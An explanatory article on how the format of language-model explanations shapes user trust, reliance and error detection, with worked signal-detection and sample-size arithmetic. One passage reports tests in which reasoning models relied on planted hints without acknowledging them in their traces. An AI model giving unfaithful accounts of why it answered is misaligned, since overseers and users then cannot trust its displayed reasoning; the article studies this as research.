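# How the format of a language model's explanations affects user trust and accuracy

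## Explanations of model answers and what users do with them

A language model is a large neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Assistants built this way, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually give reasons with their answers. A designer can present the same reasons as a paragraph, as numbered steps, as a diagram, as a case for and against, or with a list of sources. Explanation format covers the reasons' content, length, layout, evidence and stated confidence, and when they appear to the user.

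This kind of prediction produces fluent prose and very often true statements, because the training text is full of both. But a false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one, especially on subjects the training text barely covers. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, which *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* defines as a plausible output that is factually incorrect, fabricated or unsupported by evidence. These errors involve no intent to deceive, as *New sources of inaccuracy* stresses, so readers can't look for signs of lying. Hallucinations may be getting rarer, but according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the remaining wrong answers still come in polished and very confident language.

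In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise one of his own papers. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, and it did not measure memory or contain that figure. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. He writes that if it had been someone else's, nothing in the summary would have revealed the error, and that a figure as exact as 27% makes a sentence feel as if it has been checked.

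An explanation comes out of the same process as the answer. It can be just as fluent and just as wrong.

### Where the displayed reasons come from

In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the puzzle, the model might try a price of 10 cents for the ball, find that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, and then set up an equation. The model predicts each new piece of text from all the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer. Because a trace can run to many pages, some products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shorter rewrite such as "Compared the two prices and solved for the ball." A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the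 model writes after the answer, such as "A ball at $0.05 and a bat at $1.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by a dollar."

The trace, the summary and the post-hoc explanation can look similar to users, but each relates to the answer differently. The model produces the trace before the answer, so the trace may have shaped it. A summary can leave out the step where the trace went wrong. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the answer and so can't have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

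Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the model's answer, and even a trace can be unfaithful. Researchers test for faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that points to one of the options, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Models frequently don't, according to the survey of such tests in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers cut the trace short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. Reasoning models are more faithful than non-reasoning models in these tests, and traces tend to be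 faithful when the model needs them to get the task right, but *Position* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees it. An unfaithful explanation may still help its reader. Anyone can check that five cents and $1.05 make $1.10, whether the model worked that out or reproduced the answer from one of the many web pages that print the puzzle. But the reader of an unfaithful explanation doesn't learn from it that a stray hint or a bias determined the answer.

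### Trust, checking and reliance

Users who could check the addition may not do so. Trust is the user's belief that an answer or a system is right, and experimenters usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is the act of adopting the answer. After forming a belief about an answer, a user may check it thoroughly or not at all before adopting it.

*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who consult a chatbot for practical purposes, such as health advice or a product search, and who may get a hallucinated reply. It finds that studies often conflate skepticism (recognising that a response is incorrect or may need checking), verification (using one or more sources to check it) and reliance (using the response in one's decision). TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers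 Say*, which appears to report on the same review, also distinguishes checking an answer from checking it successfully.

Trust, reliance and verification can easily diverge. Someone in a hurry may doubt an answer and use it anyway, while someone more careful may look it up, find a page that repeats the mistake, and adopt it. A trust rating would miss both cases, and a count of adopted answers would include both without showing who had checked. According to TechRepublic, most of the studies in the review measured reliance, while skepticism and verification were more often goals of an intervention than measured outcomes. If a new format makes people adopt fewer answers, a designer can't tell from reliance alone whether they are checking more or just like the format less. The same article reports that warnings about hallucination had weak and mixed effects, so general advice to be careful is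 not a dependable substitute for a format that helps users check answers.

Users can rely on a model too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, as when a teacher reads the summary of Illingworth's paper and tells a class that poetry improves memory by 27%. Underreliance is rejecting the model's answer when it is right. For example, a man asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill and gets the correct figure, but he remembers that it got a sum wrong last month, so he does the arithmetic himself and pays the wrong amount.

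Reducing underreliance can easily increase overreliance, and vice versa. An explanation that persuaded users to accept every answer would eliminate underreliance, but users would also accept every wrong answer. A rise in acceptance is therefore little evidence by itself that users are judging answers better. If a format makes users accept 10 percentage points more of the right answers and 10 points more of the wrong ones, they have become more compliant but no better at judging. The useful measure is discrimination, which is how well users' acceptance separates right answers from wrong ones.

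### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines how far people follow a chatbot that is wrong. The preprint reports three preregistered experiments based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants typed in answers to seven problems. Those with access to AI had a chatbot, GPT-4o, embedded in the survey page and could choose whether to consult it. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. In both cases it sounded confident and gave a short rationale.

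In the first experiment, run in a university laboratory, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

Both percentages cover only the problems on which participants chose to consult the chatbot, so they have a narrower base than the sample of 359 suggests. Multiplying the rates for consulting and following shows that participants asked for and adopted the wrong answer on roughly 42% of all the problems for which the chatbot had one. This somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were ones people find tempting, and participants working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot had presumably reached the same mistake by themselves.

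Accuracy is the cleaner comparison because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot. Those without it answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

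Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per problem. In the third, with 450, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. The shares below again cover only problems on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
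|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The last row shows an encouraging result. With payment and feedback, people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so the gap between the two shares grew from under 8 percentage points to 34.5. They became more selective without coming to distrust the chatbot in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because the same people got both. The feedback also showed them that this chatbot was wrong about half the time, and users outside a laboratory seldom learn a chatbot's error rate so quickly. Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. Under time pressure,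 people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the statistical test gave no reliable evidence that time pressure had changed how selective they were.

Participants who trusted AI more also relied on it more. In the first experiment, the odds of following a faulty recommendation were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of additional trust in AI. However, participants completed the trust questionnaire after the problems, so using the chatbot may have influenced their ratings. People with higher scores on a short reasoning test followed faulty advice less.

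They call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts a chatbot's output with minimal scrutiny. In the pooled experiments, people adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of the cases in which they consulted a chatbot that was wrong, and all of these cases count as surrender. People overrode the chatbot and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly in the other 7.1%. The lack of scrutiny is inferred from the adoption, so a participant who thought hard about the rationale and found it convincing would be counted the same way as one who never read it. The difference matters a good deal for designing explanations, because the first participant needs a rationale whose weak point is easy to see, and the second needs a reason to read it.

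The experiments show how heavily people rely on chatbots when solving puzzles chosen for their tempting wrong answers. They don't compare explanation formats, since every answer came with the same sort of short rationale and no group saw answers without one. Shaw and Nave mention presentation format only as a likely further influence.

### What a designer can vary

Two studies suggest that explanations help users when they contain information that could cast doubt on the answer. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which explanations made people give more weight to a chatbot's advice, but less when the explanation contained hints that the advice might be poor. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' (2025) study, people answering factual questions with ChatGPT took contradictions within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. They also relied less on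 incorrect answers when the accompanying sources gave helpful information.

The table lists the main choices. Except for the points about contradictions and helpful sources, its entries are possibilities that only experiments can confirm or rule out.

| Choice | How it might help | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Two statements that contradict each other can expose a wrong answer | Coherent reasons for a wrong answer can win it more acceptance |
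| Length and tone | A short explanation that admits doubt leaves time and motive to check | Readers may take length for care, and warmth or confidence for knowledge |
| Layout | Separate steps or a graph can let the reader find the one that fails | A tidy structure can make faulty reasoning look verified |
| Sources | A relevant source lets the reader test the claim outside the model | A link can reassure people who never open it |
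| Examples | A similar case with a known answer gives the reader something to compare | A convenient example can hide the cases in which the answer fails |
| Timing | Reasons that arrive after the reader's own attempt meet an independent judgement | Reasons that arrive first can fix the reader on the model's answer |

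## Measuring whether a format works

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Two groups of users see the same answers and reasons, one group in format A and the other in format B, and decide whether to accept each answer. The format A group accepts 45 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, while the format B group accepts 35 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones.

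Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are both correct judgments, so users make 45 + 15 = 60 correct judgments with format A and 35 + 25 = 60 with format B. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would find no difference, but users reject 30% of the wrong answers with format A and 50% with format B.

| Measure | Formula | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers (H) | right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown | 90% | 70% |
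| Acceptance of wrong answers (F) | wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown | 70% | 50% |
| Rejection of wrong answers | 1 − F | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy | correct judgments ÷ all judgments | 60% | 60% |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 44% | 42% |
| Discrimination (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Criterion (c) | −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | −0.90 | −0.26 |

### Acceptance and false trust

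H and F should be reported together, because either can improve while the other gets worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that when the model's advice carried a citation, physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it carried a citation, compared with 92% without one.

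*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong given that the user judged it correct. In the invented test, users of format A accept 80 answers, of which 35 are wrong, so false trust is 44%. This is the measure to use when someone will act on every accepted answer. It doesn't count the correct answers that users reject, so a user who accepts only one answer out of 100 has a false trust of zero if that answer is correct.

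Experimenters also have to decide which answers to count, because accepting the model's answer is weak evidence of reliance if the user would have given the same answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure. Some experimenters count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Others look only at cases where the user first gave a different answer from the model's, and measure how often users switch to the model's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own when it is wrong. The physician percentages above were measured the second way. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, but that rate alone can't show whether they were right to agree.

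### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A user can reject more wrong answers by getting better at spotting them or by rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI output.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but not always, so a plot of the impressions shows two overlapping bell curves. The user accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that the user leans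 towards accepting answers, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both quantities from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. Format A has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and a c of −0.90. Format B has a d′ of 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 and a c of −0.26. The lower c for format A means that its users are much more ready to accept.

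The higher d′ for format A is weak evidence that A works better. The gap between H and F is 20 percentage points for both formats. A's d′ is larger only because moving from 70% to 90% covers more distance along a bell curve than moving from 50% to 70%, and this assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. The difference of 0.23 is also well within chance variation, because with 50 answers of each kind its standard error is about 0.4, even if every judgment is independent. It is safer to report H and F first and add d′ as a summary.

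Summarizing results with d′ and the criterion is helpful when the effect is large. In the third of Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" experiments, payment and feedback made people much more selective (d′ rose from 0.31 to about 1.2) but only slightly warier (the criterion moved from about −1.0 to −0.8).

The formulas fail when a user accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the total of that kind. Someone who accepts all four right answers then scores 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction changes the result considerably. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

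Criteria from different experiments are comparable only if the experimenters counted the same kinds of cases. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In all of these cases, a person had to abandon an answer to follow the AI. The resulting criterion, about +0.6, looks like the reverse of cognitive surrender, but it isn't directly comparable with one from Shaw and Nave's figures. Those cover people who chose to ask a chatbot and may not have had an answer yet.

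### Calibration error

Calibration concerns confidence, so measuring it requires users to state how likely they think each answer is to be right. The experimenter sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

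Suppose users report 90% confidence in 40 answers, and 28 of those (70%) are right. They report 60% confidence in another 60 answers, and 33 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the 100 answers gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 points.

Good calibration doesn't imply good discrimination. If half of the answers are right and a user gives every answer 50% confidence, the calibration error is zero, even though the user hasn't distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Small groups also inflate the calibration error, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap and chance gaps never cancel out. A short test will therefore make users look worse calibrated than they are.

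### The base rate and the cost of each error

Half of the answers in the invented test were wrong. If the model were instead right 90% of the time, and users accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, users of format A would correctly judge 0.9 × 90 = 81 right answers and 0.3 × 10 = 3 wrong ones out of every 100, a score of 84%. Users of format B would correctly judge 63 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a score of 68%. The formats tied at a base rate of 50% wrong answers but would be 16 points apart at 10%, even though users' behaviour had not changed.

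Format A wins here because its advantage is on right answers, and there are now nine times as many of those as wrong ones. If the model were right only 20% of the time, format B would win by 54% to 42%. With nine right answers for every wrong one, false trust also falls, to about 8% for format A and 7% for format B, so low false trust in a product may just mean that the model is good.

At this base rate, a user who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, higher than users of either format. But accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, and the two are seldom equally harmful. Accepting a wrong drug dose can kill someone, while rejecting a right one may only require a phone call to a pharmacist. Per 100 answers, users of format A accept 7 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones, while users of format B accept 5 and reject 27. Format B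 prevents 2 accepted errors but adds 18 needless rejections, so it is better only if an accepted error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection.

The same arithmetic covers users who accept everything (10 accepted errors) and users who reject everything (90 needless rejections).

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, as a multiple of the cost of rejecting a right one | Cheapest policy when the model is right 90% of the time |
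|---|---|
| Below 3 | Accept every answer |
| 3 to 9 | Judge with format A |
| 9 to 12.6 | Judge with format B |
| Above 12.6 | Reject every answer |

The middle rows cover such a small range because users of both formats are poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If a format made them better at this, reading the explanation would be worthwhile over a wider range of costs.

Signal detection theory gives the general rule. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion follows from three quantities: how common the signal is, how well the observer detects it, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If p is the share of answers that are right, the best criterion for accepting them is

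c = ln[(1 − p) × cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ (p × cost of rejecting a right answer)] ÷ d′

For a user with a d′ of 0.76 and a model that is right 90% of the time, the best criterion is about −2.9 if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. At that criterion, the user accepts more than 99% of the wrong answers but still makes the fewest errors overall, because they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

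The harm from rejecting an answer also depends on what the user does next, since they must usually supply another answer, which may be worse. In Berger and colleagues' model, a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. The more the AI outperforms the person, the more readily the person should accept its advice.

Some measures combine the model's error rate with users' behaviour. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies how often a model is confidently wrong by how often people rely on confident wording, and calls the product overreliance risk. This risk is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It is a sensible estimate of harm in use but a poor measure of a format, because a better model lowers it even if users are no better at judging the model's answers.

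### Why ratings can't replace behaviour

These measurements require an experiment with known right and wrong answers. Asking users which format they trust would be much easier, and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it gives the same result.

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One explanation format showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, so that participants could compare them. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Errors were visible in both formats, for example when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

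In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, in which they already knew each plate's fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were correct 64% of the time with both formats, but 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, and participants rated it slightly more trustworthy.

In the second experiment, 102 people did the actual task of judging the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation. This time the preference reversed. Of these 65 people, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful.

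| Actual task: correct answers | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| When the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People caught fewer of the AI's errors with the format they preferred and trusted more. The 3-point difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the 15-point difference in the second probably isn't (p = 0.01). This effect is not visible in overall accuracy, which is about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredients when the rows are weighted by how often the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable overall difference.

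They suspect that the reversal comes from a difference in effort. The proxy task requires people to study the explanation, but someone judging a plate of food can skip it and accept the AI's answer. A list of ingredients may also make the AI look competent while being tedious to check. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision apparently made them pay attention, so a designer who watches people think aloud may see them read more carefully than the product's users will.

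The AI in these experiments was simulated, and its explanations were pictures and short lists, so the result doesn't show that examples work better than lists for language models. The warning about method still applies. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Ratings are still useful for learning whether people will tolerate a format.

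### Designing the test

A fair test needs an answer-only condition. Without one, an experimenter can rank formats but can't tell whether any of them is better than no explanation. Palod and colleagues included such a group in an experiment with problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant saw the answer either alone or with one of four additions: the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification written afterwards, or arguments for and against.

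Comparing formats also requires keeping the content the same. If a paragraph mentions a doubtful assumption that the diagram leaves out, a difference in error detection may come from the assumption rather than the layout. The safest procedure is to write the reasons once, convert them into each format, and check that every claim survives. This isn't possible when the content itself is being tested. Palod and colleagues took answers and traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries from a second model, and justifications from a third. Their experiment compares realistic combinations of content and format, so its results can't show that format alone caused a difference.

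The wrong answers can be natural or planted. Natural errors are ones that a model made unprompted, so they are plausible in the way that users will encounter in practice. Palod and colleagues used natural errors, choosing the problems so that each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Planted errors are ones that the experimenter inserts. They allow a cleaner comparison, because one group can see a piece of reasoning intact while another sees it with a single faulty step, and the experimenter knows which step is faulty. But a planted error can be too easy or too hard to spot. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for instance, gave wrong answers that people already find tempting. If a format has done well only on planted errors, a designer should test it on natural ones before relying on it.

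Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, a far higher share than in most products. They did this because, with a nearly perfect model, people who trust everything are usually right and every format appears to work. The high error rate also supplies enough wrong answers to count. But people who see so many errors may become more suspicious than ordinary users. The step from 60% to 84% and 68% in the invented example assumed that users would keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers once errors became rare, but they may well become less careful. Running part of the test at a realistic error rate would check that assumption.

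All participants in this experiment got the same four problems out of eight, so differences on those four can't come from some people getting harder ones. The other four were drawn at random from a larger set, which guards against a result that holds only for a few hand-picked questions.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to read. Palod and colleagues paid a base fee of three dollars and a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. Participants miss the same 25 cents whether they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, so their best strategy is to maximise accuracy. A test for a medical product could deduct more for accepting a wrong answer, which should make participants who understand the payment more cautious.

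Participants' ability affects what the test measures. Someone who can solve the problem may ignore the explanation and just compare answers, while someone who can't has to judge from the explanation. Palod and colleagues wanted participants to rely on the explanation, so they recruited high-school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but were unlikely to solve exam problems this hard. Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out, or couldn't solve the problem. A designer whose users include both beginners and experts needs results for each group, because a format could help one and distract the other.

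Asking all participants to answer before they see the model's answer shows more directly who could have answered correctly without it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this in at least one part. This lets researchers measure whether people switch answers, but it also makes people think about the problem first, which many products don't do. The review also found that 20 of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise.

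### How many people a test needs

Suppose a designer hopes that a new format will raise the share of correct judgments from 60% to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The next bracket measures how much the judgments vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement to 5 points would roughly quadruple the required number.

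The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, as they would be if 353 people judged one answer each. Ten judgments by the same person are less informative than ten by different people, because some people accept nearly everything and others are good at the subject. If judgments within a person correlate at 0.1, collecting ten from each person multiplies the number of judgments required by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 671 judgments, or 68 people. Adding more questions per person helps less and less, and even with 100 questions each, the test would need 39 people per group.

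These numbers are for overall accuracy, which did not distinguish formats A and B. Only judgments of wrong answers count toward detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the rejection of wrong answers. The group needs 99 people if five of each person's ten answers are wrong, but about 353 again if only one is wrong, as with a model that is right 90% of the time. Showing that a format widens the gap between H and F by 10 points takes roughly twice as many judgments of each kind as showing a rise in one share, because chance affects both shares.

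The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, usually split across several conditions. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per condition, each judging eight answers. If the correlation between one person's judgments was again 0.1, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 77%. A smaller real difference between two formats could easily go unnoticed.

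### Separating two kinds of loss

Counting every accepted error as overreliance is flawed because it judges decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a user's own guess is 55% likely to be right and the model's answer is 90% likely. Following the model is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance against what a rational person could have achieved with the information available at the time.

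In this approach, the reliance level is the probability that a user goes with the AI when its answer differs from the user's own first answer. It excludes cases where the two answers agree, because nobody can tell which one the user followed. The next step is to compare the user's score with three others, as a hypothetical example shows.

A user and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for every correct final answer. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and the user can see that 20 of these are routine and 20 are unusual. The model is right on 16 of the routine questions and 8 of the unusual ones, and the user is right on the rest. The user follows the model on 15 questions of each kind, regardless of where it is more accurate.

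| Score | What it assumes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever is better overall, here the model | 74 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the model on routine questions and the user's own answer on unusual ones | 78 |
| Benchmark at the user's reliance level | Follow the model 30 times, starting with the routine questions | 76 |
| The user's actual score | Follow the model 15 times on each kind | 72 |

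The baseline needs no judgment about individual questions. The benchmark is the most that anyone could expect from combining the user's and the model's answers, and the 4 points between them are what good judgment could add. Guo and colleagues express the losses as shares of this amount:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the user's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the user's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

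The user follows the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements, when 20 would have been best. Following it too often loses 2 points (a reliance loss of 50%), and following it on the wrong questions loses another 4 (a discrimination loss of 100%). The losses add up to more than 100% because the user does worse than someone who always follows the model. A warning to trust the model less could recover at most 2 of the 6 lost points. To recover the other 4, the user needs help to see that the model is weak on unusual questions.

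Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's recommendations. Participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source. The researchers conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, and that adjusting people's overall trust would achieve less.

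The framework can also help identify experiments that could not have shown a benefit. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was far better at the task than they were. The benchmark was barely higher than the baseline, so even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by combining their own judgment with the AI's. A designer can run this check on pilot data before paying for a full test.

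The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the outcome of each distinct case as something a rational person could have known, which sets the benchmark too high and tends to exaggerate the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and report that their conclusions held. The method also requires users' own answers, from the same people or comparable ones, and assumes that the final decision is a choice between the user's answer and the AI's. This assumption suits multiple-choice questions better than essays, where a user may keep part of what the model wrote.

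## Deciding whether to show an explanation at all

The answer-only condition in an experiment is also a possible product design. A product can give only an answer, add a number showing the model's confidence, or explain its reasons. Explanations take time to read and can lead users to accept a wrong answer, so designers need grounds for expecting one to help before they choose between a paragraph and a diagram.

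### What makes an explanation useful

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) considers a person who makes the final decision after receiving an AI's recommendation. The goal is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is correct.

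They give the example of an AI that says a maze has a path from entrance to exit. The person can trust the answer and be right as often as the AI, or solve the maze and be right as often as they would be alone. Neither approach is more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone. But if the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, accept it if it doesn't, and solve the maze themselves only if it does.

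Even an inaccurate AI can be worth consulting if its explanations let people verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let the person tell when it is right. The person accepts the AI's answer in those cases and classifies the other images alone, so their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

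Many problems in computer science are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take exponentially long to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring one link at a time. The bat-and-ball puzzle is a simpler example.

Most of the explanations researchers have tested don't work this way. They show which parts of the input influenced the AI, which seldom settles whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld give an example in which an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is a plausible reason for the label, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. In another example, the AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. Both explanations are highlighted text, but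 only the second lets the reader verify the answer.

In the film review example, the AI gives a credible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who spots the bad reason may then reject the answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Similarly, in the maze example, a path through a wall shows that the AI's solution fails, but the maze may still have a solution.

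How much a reader can verify also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, drawing the path to that exit helps little, because the person still has to find the other two routes to compare them. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing paths to all three exits would let the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They did not test this, and the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit. If the conjecture is right, an assistant that picks one option from several should say something about the options it rejected.

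On this view, verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. A faithful display of a large model's numerical weights, for instance, would be useless to almost anyone. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths over time. They also note that readers need some knowledge of the subject to verify an answer, because they must be able to recognise a correct solution.

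For evidence, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 combinations of study and task. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is often debatable. One of the five is Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of a trivia game. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, had listed the same study among those without complementary performance, because the AI outplayed even top trivia players.

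### What checking costs the reader

A checkable explanation doesn't help a reader who skips it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat skipping as a choice. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort. Solving the task oneself or checking the AI's answer takes time and thought but makes a correct result more likely. People choose whichever option seems more worthwhile, usually without consciously weighing the two.

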